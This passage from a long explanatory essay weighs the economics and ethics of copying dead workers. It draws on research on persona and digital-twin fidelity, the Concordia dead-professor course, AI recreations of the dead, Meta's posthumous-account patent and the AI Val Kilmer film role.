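In the story, MMAcevedo's performance starts to fall in the early 2060s, about thirty years after the scan. The scan contains no knowledge of technology, politics or society after 2031, a problem the fictional encyclopedia calls context drift. By 2075 its English and Spanish are also out of date, so users have to write instructions in the English or Spanish of 2031. If the languages change too much, users may need to explain tasks with pictures.

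*A Literary Analysis of "Lena" from an AI Perspective* (Mercator, 2023) pointed out that language models already go out of date in a similar way. In 2023 a friend of Mercator's asked Snapchat's chatbot who ruled England, and it named Queen Elizabeth II, who had died the previous September. A reader on Hacker News made the same comparison with programming, where models do much worse with code libraries released after their training ended. In these cases the knowledge went out of date far sooner than it does in the story. How soon an expert's knowledge would go out of date depends on the trade. Dams stand for decades and old gates keep making the same noises, so Vik might stay useful much longer than a programmer or a lawyer whose statutes change every year.

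A frozen template is dependable because it doesn't change. If Vik's firm has tested a thousand copies and none tried to call her sister, it can expect much the same of the next copy, as long as her hour resembles the tests. But the template becomes more out of date each year the firm keeps it unchanged.

The firm could leave the template unchanged and brief each copy on what is new. A ten-minute briefing would take up a sixth of a copy's hour-long life, and it would grow longer every year. It would also give Vik facts but no practice, so she could know that new gates have composite seals without ever having heard one fail.

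Saving a copy after the briefing is cheaper, but it creates a new template, so the firm can no longer rely on its old tests. The new Vik may have learned that she is dead, or how many copies came before her. Proper retraining raises the same problem and costs more. If the firm spends $1 million a year on retraining and runs forty computers around the clock, this adds $2.85 to each hour of work, which is more than the hourly cost of the hardware.

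Hanson's point about merging makes updating harder still. The copies in the field, each at a different dam, are best placed to learn what has changed. If the firm cannot combine their experience, it must either choose one copy as the next template and lose what the others learned, or maintain a separate template for every dam and pay to test each one.

Retraining would also change who Vik is. If she lost 0.1 per cent of herself each working day of retraining, the amount Turchin thinks people lose overnight, she would keep about 78 per cent after 250 days. A living Vik would have forgotten just as much, but she would have had some choice about what to learn and what to let go. The firm would make those choices for the copy, and if it used Shulman's method, it would keep whichever copy scored best in each round. A copy who worries less about where she is would probably listen better and so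 score higher. After ten rounds, the firm might have an excellent modern inspector who no longer thinks of calling her sister.

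## Experiments in reproducing a writer's or thinker's work from records

Retraining a template makes sense only if its copies could do the job to begin with. Nobody can test that on a reconstructed person yet, but researchers have built personas of particular people from their books, interviews and survey answers, and compared the personas with the people themselves or with human imitators. Most of these experiments measure how closely a persona resembles the person. Few measure whether it can do that person's work, which would matter more to an employer.

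### Imitating an author's style

The clearest success so far is in imitating prose style. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared three general models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. The models and writers worked from the same briefs, each containing twenty excerpts from a prize-winning author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie, a description of the author's style and an outline of the new passage. Each writer received $75 to write up to 450 words in that author's style, with no time limit.

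The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared unlabeled pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by a machine, and chose the better-written one. In a separate test of style, they also saw the real passage by the author being imitated and chose the closer imitation. The writers never judged their own passages.

With only the brief, the models lost badly among the trained writers. The researchers then tried fine-tuning, which means training a general model further on a narrower body of text. They bought the complete works of thirty of the authors, cut them into short excerpts and had GPT-4o describe the events in each. For each author, they trained a separate version of GPT-4o to turn the descriptions back into the author's own words, leaving out the excerpts on which they had based the test. This reversed the trained writers' preferences. Converted from odds ratios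 into percentages, the machine's passage won this share of comparisons:

| | Trained writers, style | Trained writers, quality | General readers, style | General readers, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief only | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

Fine-tuning also cut the share of passages that a detection program recognised as machine-written, from 97 per cent of those written from a brief alone to 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones.

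Training a model and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The trained writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, but the model produces only raw text that somebody still has to plan and edit. The amount an author had published had no visible effect on the quality of the imitation.

The training price was $25 per million tokens, which are word fragments of roughly four characters. Hanne Vik's archive holds less than 100 megabytes of text, so training a model on all of it would cost at most about $625. If each copy had the $20-a-year advantage used in the earlier break-even calculation, forty copies would recover the training cost within a year. But the copies may not have that advantage, and any rival with another engineer's archive could train a model just as cheaply.

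Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the models with other imitators rather than with the authors themselves. A model could write a better 450-word imitation of Han Kang than a writing student and still be unable to write her next novel. Each brief also outlined a passage the author had already written, so the model didn't have to invent the content. Nobody knows whether readers would still prefer the models' passages if they knew a machine had written them.

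Some of the trained writers were shaken to learn what they had preferred. *Can Good Writing Be Generative*, a 2026 follow-up, describes interviews in which many of them argued that the value of writing lies in its process and intention, not in the quality of the prose. A publisher who pays for finished text may not care about that, but the writers had identified a gap in the experiment. It left out the choice of what to write about, which is a large part of an author's work.

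### A model of Daniel Dennett

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, including 15 books and 269 articles. Dennett was then alive, and they put ten philosophical questions to him and to the model, which answered each question four times. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's philosophy then tried to pick his answer from the five.

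The experts picked out Dennett's answer 51 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. If each expert either recognised his answer or guessed blindly, they recognised it about 39 per cent of the time. GPT-3 is very weak by current standards, so a newer model would probably fool them more often. But the test measured whether a paragraph sounded like Dennett, and a paragraph can do that without being good philosophy.

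Eric Schwitzgebel's 2025 blog post *DigiDan's "Mistake"* returned to a question on which more experts chose an answer from the model than chose Dennett's. The question was whether anyone could build a robot that has beliefs. Eleven experts thought the model's answer, that some existing robots already have beliefs, was Dennett's. Only five chose Dennett's actual answer, that smart machines lack beliefs because they cannot act on them.

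The experts knew Dennett's work well. For most of his career, he argued that something has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as though it does, and he thought chess computers met this test. He became more sceptical about AI late in life, but his later writing on the subject made up only a small part of the model's training data. Schwitzgebel therefore describes a digital replica as a snapshot, or an average, of what a person produced over time.

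A model that averages an engineer's views over her career could be dangerous. Suppose Vik approved one type of seal for thirty-five years, then saw it fail and condemned it in every report for her last five years. If she wrote about it equally often throughout, seven-eighths of her reports favour the seal, and a model trained on all of them equally might approve it. A reader of the blog post suggested giving recent work more weight. Schwitzgebel agreed that this should be possible, but warned that relying too heavily on a small amount of text can give strange or unstable results. The firm would also have to notice the error without Vik there to contradict her model, as Dennett could contradict his, and most of her reports would support the model's answer.

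Bhavya Sharma, a student of Schwitzgebel's who built a replica of him, argues that all such replicas must trade fidelity against novelty. A perfectly faithful replica could only quote its subject, while one with too much novelty becomes generic. Quoting Vik might be enough for a dam she had inspected many times, but at a new dam her copies would have to say things she never said, and much of that would come from the general model.

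### Predicting how people will answer

Surveys allow much larger tests, because researchers can compare a persona's answers with the person's own. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments, then repeated these tests two weeks later.

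The researchers gave a general model each person's transcript and survey answers, except the answer to the question being tested, and told it to respond as that person. The latest version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulation matched the person's answer 72.8 per cent of the time. With only demographic details such as age and politics, the match rate was 60.4 per cent. Always choosing the most popular answer would have scored 59.3 per cent.

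The participants gave the same answer two weeks later only 79.5 per cent of the time, so the simulation reproduced their answers about 92 per cent as often as they did themselves. Turchin's strict criterion for being the same person requires behaviour to be 99.9 per cent similar. Living people would fail that test on this measure, although survey answers are a narrow and rather noisy kind of behaviour.

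The simulation needed only a fairly short record. When Park and colleagues deleted 80 per cent of each interview, the accuracy of the interview-only simulation fell from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. However, the interviewer had asked people to describe themselves, and the transcripts contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. Vik wrote her emails to get gates repaired, so they would probably contain much less about her opinions.

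The personal data did not help predict what people did with money in games that tested generosity, trust and cooperation. Park and colleagues scored each prediction by its distance from the person's choice on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.29 with the interview and surveys, 0.27 with demographics alone, and 0.28 when they predicted the average choice for everyone. People differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Inspecting a dam is very different from playing a trust game, but these results are a reason not to assume that a persona that talks like someone will also decide as that person would.

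*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public dataset for building "digital twins", its term for personas of living people. The dataset contains answers from over 2,000 people to more than 500 questions. In the first tests, the twins were 72 per cent accurate on withheld questions, or 88 per cent of people's consistency in repeating their own answers. The original version of Park's simulations had reached 85 per cent on the equivalent measure.

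These figures come from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), by Peng, Gui and colleagues, including Toubia. The researchers then gave the same twins a harder test, inviting the original participants back for 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, luxury goods and hiring algorithms, with 164 outcomes in total. They measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer came to the person's. If the person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin scored 0.833.

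Digital twins given all the personal data scored 0.748 on average, compared with 0.746 for a model given only demographic data, 0.734 for a model given nothing about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. The general model therefore accounted for 0.105 of the 0.119 improvement over chance, and the personal data for the remaining 0.014.

Peng and colleagues also checked whether the twins' answers reflected differences between people, for example by being higher for people who gave higher answers. Personal data helped more on this measure, but the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers was still weak. It averaged 0.20 with the personal data, 0.15 with demographics alone and 0.08 with no information. Changing the model, including to Gemini 3 Pro, did not help much, and the best version reached 0.23.

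Park's results look much better than Peng's, partly because Park and colleagues used people's accounts of their lives and attitudes to predict more of their attitudes, while Peng and colleagues asked about new topics. Opus 5.5 may also be better at using personal details. In Park's tests, the full simulation matched the person 73 per cent of the time and matched a generic simulation 64 per cent of the time, whereas Peng's twins were closer to the generic model than to the people.

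If records work best on questions close to their own subject, Vik's firm should benefit, since her archive and the firm's questions are both about dams. The firm could also build personas of living inspectors, measure the personas' errors and use them to correct Vik's persona. A later project, *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026), calibrates in a similar way, treating what a twin says as a prediction about a person. It also examines the added difficulty of applying a correction from one group of people to another, which the firm would face if Vik differed much from the living inspectors.

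### Copies that know more than the original

Peng's twins also tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with objectively correct answers, even when their human counterparts did not, a fault that an employer might welcome. The twins were also more rational than people, except in famous experiments, where they often reproduced the published result, probably because the general model's training data included that result.

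Suppose, with invented figures, that Vik would have judged 90 out of 100 gates correctly and the general model alone would judge 95. A perfect replica of Vik would also get 90 right, but a poor replica that kept using the general model's knowledge could get 95, so the firm would be better off with the poor one.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose Vik and the model disagree about ten gates and she is right about six of them. A persona that always follows her gets two more gates right than the model would. If it follows her only half the time, at random, the expected gain falls to one. Peng's twins did drift toward the generic model. Their answers differed from its answers by an average of 0.175, and from their own humans' by 0.252. This drift would tend to remove Vik's unusual judgements, which are the main reason to copy her.

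The drift also affects opinions. Compared with their human counterparts, the twins gave answers that were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and treated online targeting as less of an intrusion on their privacy. If Vik's firm asked her persona whether she would have minded any of this, the answer might be biased towards no.

### Telling a model that it is an expert

The simplest persona only names a role. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such personas by giving GPT-4o mini 1,140 questions, with and without an instruction to answer as an expert such as a cardiologist or a software architect. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers out of five, with no indication of which prompt had produced each one.

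Accuracy hardly changed, averaging 4.054 with no role, 4.052 with a simple instruction to be an expert, and 4.005 when the system chose the most suitable of 38 detailed roles. The detailed roles raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. They helped slightly with requests for advice, especially in medicine and psychology, but did worse than no role on explanations. Xiao and colleagues found that answers given in a role were also longer. Since AI judges can favour long answers, length may explain some of the increase in the depth score.

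*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports a clearer loss of accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6 per cent without a persona to 68.0 per cent with a very short one and 66.3 per cent with a long one. In one example, a model was asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36, since only one of the 36 combinations totals less than 3. With a mathematician persona, it counted nine such combinations.

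Hu and colleagues suggest that the persona shifts a model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts. Personas did help with some tasks that depend on format or tone, such as writing professional emails and extracting information from text.

Models trained to reason at length, by contrast, scored higher in reasoning, coding and science with every persona. Even a writing expert made them better at coding, and experts in the right field had little or no advantage over random ones. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to the longer instructions, which seem to prompt more reasoning. Both papers used models that are small by current standards, so the numbers may not hold for newer ones, but neither gives much reason to think that naming an expert gives a model that expert's ability.

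If this is also true of personas of real people, the skill comes from the general model, and the persona adds only the dead person's manner. Vik's copies would inspect dams as well as the general model could and write up the results in her voice. A client who misses Vik might pay for that, but an employer who only wants sound dam gates would have no reason to.

However, Vik's archive might contain facts that the model lacks, while an instruction to act as an expert contains none. The expert-persona experiments therefore don't measure how much such facts would help.

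### Measuring what a person's records add

Developers of AI agents have a direct way to measure this. They often give an agent a "skill", which is a file of instructions and reference material for a particular kind of task. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) describes a system that runs the same agent on the same tasks with and without a skill. The difference is the skill's contribution, or lift:

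lift = score with the skill − score without it

The system's developers, who worked with 145 skills, point out that lift can shrink even as the agent improves, because a better agent needs less help. Suppose an agent finds 60 faults in 100 on its own and 80 with a file made from Vik's archive. A later agent finds 85 on its own and 90 with the file. The firm catches more faults, but the lift from Vik's file has fallen from 20 to 5. If the file's value is proportional to the extra faults it helps the agent find, the firm needs four times as many copy-years to recover what it spent.

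Lift also depends on the agent's other skills. If the firm has already loaded the notes of Okafor, the living inspector, those notes may contain much of what Vik knew.

To separate the effect of Vik's knowledge from that of her manner, the firm would need another test. It could give one agent her archive as ordinary reference documents and another the same archive with instructions to think and write like her. If both find the same faults, her records are useful but imitating her adds nothing, and the firm would have no commercial reason to create forty workers who believe they are Hanne Vik.

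### Replicas of departed staff

Some firms already train digital workers on former employees' chat histories, documents and patterns of decision-making, according to a 2026 report by the Chinese news organisation Caixin, cited in *When workers become 'skills'*, an article about gaps in AI governance. The digital workers reportedly carry on the former employees' tasks. The article argues that existing rules do not settle who owns such a system, who benefits from it or who is responsible for its mistakes.

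An open-source project called Colleague Skill made the idea famous in China. Ben Jiang reported in the South China Morning Post that the project is billed as a way to turn co-workers' abilities into files anyone can download, and that it spread partly as a joke among young workers worried about their jobs. It also offers personas of Steve Jobs and the Buddha. The Buddha left no writings, so his persona must rely on what other people wrote, much of which general models have already been trained on.

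Living people are also making replicas of themselves. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the financial technology company Circle, trained an agent on his podcast interviews, public writing and internal messages. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) reports that he first used it to help with drafts, then opened it to more than 1,000 employees because he was so impressed by how well it captured his thinking. His approval is some evidence that it resembles him, but not that its advice is good. Employees also have a reason to listen to it while he is in charge and can overrule it. A replica of a dead chief executive would have no such authority unless a living person gave it some.

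There are fewer published measurements than products, and the measurements mostly concern recovering information. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) describes an agent that questions employees one after another to piece together descriptions of a company's database tables. The agent recovered 94.9 per cent of the information it sought, often without speaking to the information's original source. It had not yet been tested with real employees.

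This suggests that Vik's colleagues could still know some of what she knew, and that the firm could collect it by asking them. But it would get only what she had told somebody. The researchers call their target tacit knowledge because nobody had documented it, but a database table is easy to describe once somebody asks, while Vik's ability to hear when a gate is failing may not be.

*Can AI Guess What You Know*, a 2026 paper, describes a test in which language models estimate a person's knowledge from workplace chat logs and the person then rates their own understanding of the same subjects. This is a sensible way to find out whether a departed colleague's messages reflect real expertise, but it requires the colleague to answer. A firm can usually still reach someone who has left for another job. It could not ask Vik, so it would have to guess whether she never mentioned a subject because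 she knew nothing about it or because nobody had asked her.

### What records leave out

Tacit skill, in the stricter sense, is an ability people have but cannot fully explain. The author models in Chakrabarty's experiment learned to turn a description of events into an author's prose. A model trained the same way on Vik's reports would learn to turn a description of a fault into a report like hers, but someone else would still have to find the fault.

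Finished work also leaves out failed attempts. Published novels omit the chapters their authors threw away, so a model trained on the novels has no examples of what the author rejected. Vik may have considered four explanations for a vibration and written up one. A trainee beside her would have heard why she dropped the other three, and might have learned when to stop suspecting a worn bearing. Chat messages and rough notes preserve some of this reasoning, so an archive that includes them could be worth more to the firm than one limited to finished work.

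None of these experiments tested anything people do with their hands. Vik may have pressed her palm against a gate's housing, or known where to stand to hear the hinges over the falling water. Video might show where she stood and for how long, but not what she felt through the steel, which she probably never thought to write down.

The ability to learn is harder still to recover, because a record of someone's conclusions does not show how she would respond to new evidence. A reader of Schwitzgebel's post suggested that Dennett changed his mind about machines by thinking further, and that a model would have to question itself to do the same. Schwitzgebel found this plausible and thought a model that could reason this way might have reached Dennett's later view on its own.

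Vik's forty years of reports contain some evidence of how she learned. They might show that she missed a cracked hinge in 1998 and checked every hinge twice from then on. A model could easily copy the double check. To learn as she did, it would also have to infer from a few such episodes how much one failure changed her mind, and apply that to a kind of failure she never saw. Newer general models may well learn from new failures better than she did, but they would learn in their own way.

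## A dead professor's course and other present uses of the dead

In January 2021 Aaron Ansuini, a student at Concordia University in Montreal, wanted to ask his art history professor, François-Marc Gagnon, about a collector mentioned in an online lecture. He searched for Gagnon's email and found a memorial page. Gagnon had died on 28 March 2019, and the lectures were recordings. According to The Concordian's *An eConcordia class is continuing to use online course content*, Ansuini had also received an unsigned email about the course and assumed Gagnon had sent it.

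The university was showing videos that Gagnon had made for this course, not using a model of him, so the quality of a reconstruction was not at issue. But the case raises practical questions that Hanne Vik's firm would also face, such as who owns the material and who does the rest of the job.

### Who made the course and who ran it

Gagnon recorded the lectures for eConcordia, which *Dead Man Teaching* (Bartlett, 2021) describes as a joint operation between the university and the consulting company KnowledgeOne. The course had 200 students. Its official instructor was Marco Deyasi, an art historian who did not specialise in Canadian art. He had started at Concordia after Gagnon's death and thought Gagnon had retired. Deyasi told Bartlett that he had little contact with students and mostly oversaw the teaching assistants who marked their work. *How a Dead Professor Is Teaching a University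 Art History Class* (Kneese, 2021) reports that there were two assistants.

*Class led by dead professor spotlights COVID-era content rights* (Elks, 2021) reports that Concordia declined to say who held the copyright to Gagnon's lectures. The university told CTV News for *Virtually normal* that its agreement with the faculty association gave it a ten-year licence on such work, and that it could also make separate deals with course developers. It would not discuss Gagnon's case. A law professor at McGill University told CTV that professors generally own what they produce, while universities keep a right to use it for some period or forever. If that was the arrangement here, Gagnon's heirs may own the lectures but be unable to withdraw them.

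The university said it pays professors for recording lectures, but gave no details. Gagnon's son did not remember his father mentioning a contract or payment. Another academic told Bartlett that universities often pay a lump sum and can then use a course for as long as they like. If Gagnon was paid this way, his family would get nothing from later runs of the course, though 200 students paying about $1,000 each would bring in roughly $200,000 each time.

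Gagnon might not have minded. His son recalled that his father was "ecstatic" about recordings that could reach more people and stay in use. But the son did not know that the university was still using them, and he thought it should have told the students that their professor was dead.

The university compared the lectures to a textbook. Ansuini objected that teachers are not reusable objects. The two differ partly because few students expect a textbook's author to answer an email, whereas a professor on video seems available. CogDogBlog's *Dead Professors Society* (2021) noted that the course outline listed Deyasi as the instructor, with an address for questions, and Gagnon as the lecturer, without mentioning that he had died. Concordia later added his death to his biography, which dealt with the confusion but not with ownership or pay.

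### Whether Gagnon replaced anyone

Kneese called the case a perfect metaphor for higher education, in which the dead can "literally replace living faculty members". CogDogBlog called this sensationalist, and Deyasi agreed in a comment. Another reader mentioned the physicist Richard Feynman, whose lectures teachers have kept using since his death in 1988.

The recordings probably saved the university some teaching. Deyasi's other courses were limited to around 90 students each, so 200 students would have filled three classes of that size, each needing a lecturer. But the saving began when Gagnon made the videos, since a university can show a living professor's recordings to just as many people. His death meant he could no longer correct the lectures, ask for more money or object to how the university used them.

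Professional bodies disagreed with Concordia about what was normal. In Times Higher Education's *Dead professor's course alerts faculty to Covid-era rights* (2021), a lawyer for the American Association of University Professors said that most universities' policies would not allow a course based mainly on a dead professor's lectures. A reader replied with a possible counterexample, an online diploma that took about a third of its content from lectures by a Columbia University professor who had died the year before.

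### Fifty recreations of the dead

Gagnon's videos could only repeat what he had said, but with generative AI, people can make the dead say something new. In *Artificially alive*, Divon and Pentzold (2025) analysed 50 cases from the United States, Europe, the Near East and East Asia.

*AI Can Make the Dead Talk*, an essay in allAfrica, describes a collection of more than 70 cases of AI recreations of dead people, which were especially common on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. The researchers noted who had made each one, with what data and tools, and for what purpose, then grouped the cases by what they had in common. A collection like this can show what people do with the dead but not how often they do it. Researchers are also much less likely to notice a family's private chatbot than a video with a million views.

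Divon and Pentzold call the use of famous dead people for entertainment "spectacularization". The Jerusalem Post describes an example from Israel's Independence Day in 2023, when a television production recreated the singer Ofra Haza, who died in 2000, as a hologram. Haza appeared to sing a duet with the pop star Noa Kirel of one of Kirel's hits, which Haza had never sung.

"Sociopoliticization" means using victims of violence for political or commemorative purposes. In one American case, an AI recreation of someone killed in a road-rage incident addressed a court. In videos from Tanzania, a recreated murder victim warns other women not to travel alone. The makers of the videos chose the warning, but it carries more authority because viewers hear it from a victim.

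The third mode, "mundanization", covers ordinary people who talk to recreations of their own relatives. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) mentions a Chinese company, Super Brain, whose replicas of the dead can make phone and video calls. Some customers reportedly use them to hide a death from an elderly relative.

Divon and Pentzold use the term "spectral labor" for what these uses have in common. The dead become "involuntary sources of data, likeness, and affect", which other people extract, circulate and make money from without the consent of the dead. "Affect" here means emotion, such as the grief and nostalgia that make people watch.

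The definition fits some cases better than others. The family of the late actor Yehuda Barkan approved an advertisement that used him to sell hamburgers, but their approval does not show that he would have agreed. A mother who recreates her son's voice for herself may earn nothing from it, although the company that sells her the software does. Gagnon falls outside the definition if he agreed to indefinite use of his lectures, even though the university may have earned more from him than anyone earned from many of the AI recreations.

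### Meta's patent

Divon told 404 Media, for its article *Meta's AI Patent to Simulate Dead People*, that most of the recreations in the study were separate projects by families, advocacy groups, museums or startups. A social media company could do the same for millions of people at once.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, received a US patent on 30 December 2025 for a system that could keep a user's account active during a long break or after death. According to Malwarebytes' *Meta patents AI that could keep you posting from beyond the grave* (2026), the system would train a language model on the user's posts, comments, chats, voice messages and likes. The model would then respond to other people's posts and messages, and could simulate calls.

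The patent justifies this partly by its benefit to other users. It describes an inactive account's effect on them as "much more severe and permanent" when the owner is dead. The cyberpsychologist Elaine Kasket told Munis (2026), in *Want to live forever?*, that this treats death "like an engagement problem".

Meta's spokesperson told Munis, "We have no plans to move forward with this example," though the company intended to keep exploring uses of language models. Microsoft had earlier patented a chatbot based on a person's messages and posts, and also said it had no plans to build it. Meta's patent shows that the company considered the idea and wanted the legal right to it, but is weak evidence that dead users' accounts will start posting.

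If Meta did build the system, Vik's account might comment on her sister's holiday photographs. Her sister might reply and spend ten more minutes on Facebook, where Meta could show her advertisements. Meta did not pay Vik for her comments while she was alive either, but Vik could stop writing them. A simulation would stop only if somebody with authority over the account wanted to turn it off and knew how.

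The default setting would therefore matter a lot. Divon worries that doing nothing could come to count as agreement, and asks whether people might get something like a "digital DNR", after the medical order not to resuscitate. Meta lets relatives remove a dead person's account or turn it into a memorial that nobody can log in to. A system that simulated only people who had asked for it would avoid most of Divon's objection, but it would probably have far fewer users.

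### Ghosts that earn money

Morris, of Google DeepMind, and Brubaker, of the University of Colorado Boulder, expect more capable recreations. They use the term "generative ghost" for an AI agent that represents a dead person, produces new material in character and can carry out tasks. They contrast it with Fredbot, a chatbot that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made to represent his father. Fredbot answers only with exact quotations from his father's writings.

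A ghost might tell a widow how to repair the kitchen tap or advise a great-grandchild who is about to marry. It might also do paid work. Morris and Brubaker suggest that a dead author's ghost could keep writing novels to support the author's descendants, and that this might replace life insurance for some people.

That seems unlikely for most people, if Hanson is right about copied workers. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurance policy would pay Vik's sister $300,000. A ghost that earned $15,000 a year more than it cost to run would take twenty years to match that, ignoring interest. But competition from ghosts with similar skills would eliminate most of that income, while the insurer would still owe the $300,000. A famous novelist's ghost might keep its income because readers want that novelist's work, but few dam inspectors have that advantage.

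A ghost could also cost the family money. Morris and Brubaker warn of a "second death", when the family grieves again because a ghost has stopped working, for example because the estate can no longer afford the maintenance fees. If Vik's ghost earned less than its fee, her sister would have to pay the difference or lose the ghost too.

Morris and Brubaker's paper is speculative and contains no trials or estimates of earnings. They list employers among those who might create a ghost of someone else, and they ask whether a ghost should be able to continue paid work in the dead person's profession. They suggest that people could decide this while alive, using end-of-life planning tools. Many people would start with a generative clone, an agent that answers routine emails for a living person and becomes a ghost when that person dies. If Vik had used one at work, her firm might have had a working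 persona of her on the day she died, along with her corrections to it.

### What somebody takes, and from whom

Nothing in these cases is known to experience work. A video of Gagnon lecturing does not get tired, and there is no good evidence that a hologram of Haza dislikes singing. Whether it is ethical to create a worker who could suffer is a separate question.

Gagnon did his work in front of a camera before he died. In an essay for the University of Helsinki, Kasket borrows Karl Marx's term "dead labour" for cases like his. Marx meant the machines, tools and infrastructure that earlier generations built and that living people still use. Recorded lectures fit this description well. They raise the familiar questions of whether Gagnon got a fair price for them and whether he understood how long the buyer could use them.

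Vik's claim to her work is weaker than Gagnon's. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Elks that work done for an employer usually belongs to the employer. Academics have pushed for an exception because they think university ownership would threaten their freedom. Vik was a salaried engineer, so her firm probably owns her reports. But the firm paid her to inspect dams, and she had no reason to think her reports would also be used to replace her.

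"Appropriation" describes most of the other cases better than "labor" does, because it emphasizes what somebody took. The dead person may lose control over what she appears to say, and her heirs may lose a fee. Data protection law offers limited help. The European Union's main law excludes the dead, though France lets people leave instructions for their data.

The word doesn't cover another kind of loss. Suppose Vik's firm uses her recreated voice to narrate a safety video and would otherwise have paid a living narrator $2,000. If the firm asks nobody, her heirs lose whatever they could have charged. If it pays them $500, they have no complaint about the money, but the narrator still loses $2,000. "Labor" is a useful term here because the recreation does a job that somebody would have been paid to do. *Commodifying death* (2025) goes further and treats such systems as platform workers. But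 paying wages to Vik's voice would help nobody unless a living person received them.

Appropriation also suggests a fixed object, such as a photograph, but a persona can keep producing new statements. If Vik's persona approved a dangerous gate, her name would be on a decision she never made. Much of what the persona said would come from the general model, so her heirs would have a good claim to her name and voice but a weaker one to all of the persona's earnings.

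### The living people behind the dead

In these cases, living people do most of what is ordinarily called work. At Concordia, Deyasi and the teaching assistants ran a course that students associated with Gagnon. Kneese compared the assistants' position to "ghost work", a term for the poorly paid, mostly invisible work that keeps internet services running.

A reader of Times Higher Education told a similar story from the early 1980s. A publisher went to a Scottish university to meet the professor who edited a medical journal, and learned from his secretary that he had been dead for nearly a year. She had been selecting the articles herself. The story is only an anecdote. It involved no AI, and the professor presumably still got the credit for editing the journal.

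Digital recreations need upkeep too. In the University of Helsinki's *Mining the dead*, Kneese points out that files decay, devices fail and startups close, so later generations must maintain what they inherit. Most of the early companies that promised to pass a dead person's data down through a family disappeared before they could do so. Social media companies also depend on content moderators, many of whom have insecure jobs in poorer countries. An estimate of what a recreation earns should subtract the cost of all this labor, including the value of relatives' unpaid work.

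Other living people may lose work. Kasket asks whether students would rather learn physics from an interactive simulation of Stephen Hawking or from someone who has just finished a doctorate. A new lecturer who is never hired cannot build a career like Gagnon's. Divon expects AI models to replace some of the actors and social media personalities who present products. Those models need not imitate anyone dead, so a ban on using the dead would not save the presenters' jobs. Morris and Brubaker say that an economy with many working ghosts might stagnate if the ghosts held on to old ideas.

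Actors have already gone on strike over similar fears. A former part-time teacher at Concordia recalled in a comment on CogDogBlog that the part-time teachers' union had tried to keep other people from taking over its members' online courses. The union's terms were so strict that members could hardly make any courses for eConcordia. This protected them from competing with their own recordings, but they also lost the chance to earn money by making courses.

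## Dead performers, their estates and the actors' union

The union contract for American film actors has rules on replacing people, living or dead, with recordings and models of them. The union, SAG-AFTRA, represents about 160,000 performers and uses the term "digital replica" for a computer-made likeness of a real person's voice or appearance. If the person is dead, a producer usually needs permission from the estate, meaning the heirs or representatives who hold the rights to the likeness.

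Hanne Vik's firm would need almost nobody's agreement to use her archive. A film producer who wants to recreate a dead star has to deal with the estate and often with the union, and a living actor may want the same part. In the last two years, these interests have conflicted over a film with Val Kilmer and a video game with James Earl Jones's voice.

### Kilmer's unfilmed role

About five years before his death, Kilmer agreed to play Father Fintan, a Catholic priest with Cherokee heritage, in "As Deep as the Grave". The film is an independent drama about Ann and Earl Morris, archaeologists who worked in Arizona in the 1920s. Its writer and director, Coerte Voorhees, wrote the role for Kilmer, but Kilmer had throat cancer and never made it to the set. The production went ahead without the character. Kilmer died of pneumonia in April 2025, aged 65.

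The filmmakers later decided the story needed Father Fintan after all. According to Newsday (2026), they approached Kilmer's children, Mercedes and Jack, who supported generating him with AI. The estate gave permission, supplied archive footage and received a fee.

Lang (2026), in *Val Kilmer resurrected by AI in new film*, reports that the filmmakers used family pictures of the young Kilmer and footage from his last years to show the priest over several decades. They also used recordings of his voice. Voorhees watched the film "Heat" ten times to study how Kilmer moved. He then spent most of a summer on the scenes, partly because Kilmer looked slightly older in some shots than in others. His brother John, the producer, put the cost in "the thousands".

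The replica is on screen for about an hour and 17 minutes, which would be 43 per cent of a three-hour film, but the final length is uncertain. In December 2026, The A.V. Club's *Cinematic necromancers say AI Val Kilmer could be "an Avatar moment"* (2026) reported that Voorhees was still cutting the film down from four and a half hours. The filmmakers had hoped to release it in 2026, but ABC News' *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026) gives the expected date as 2027.

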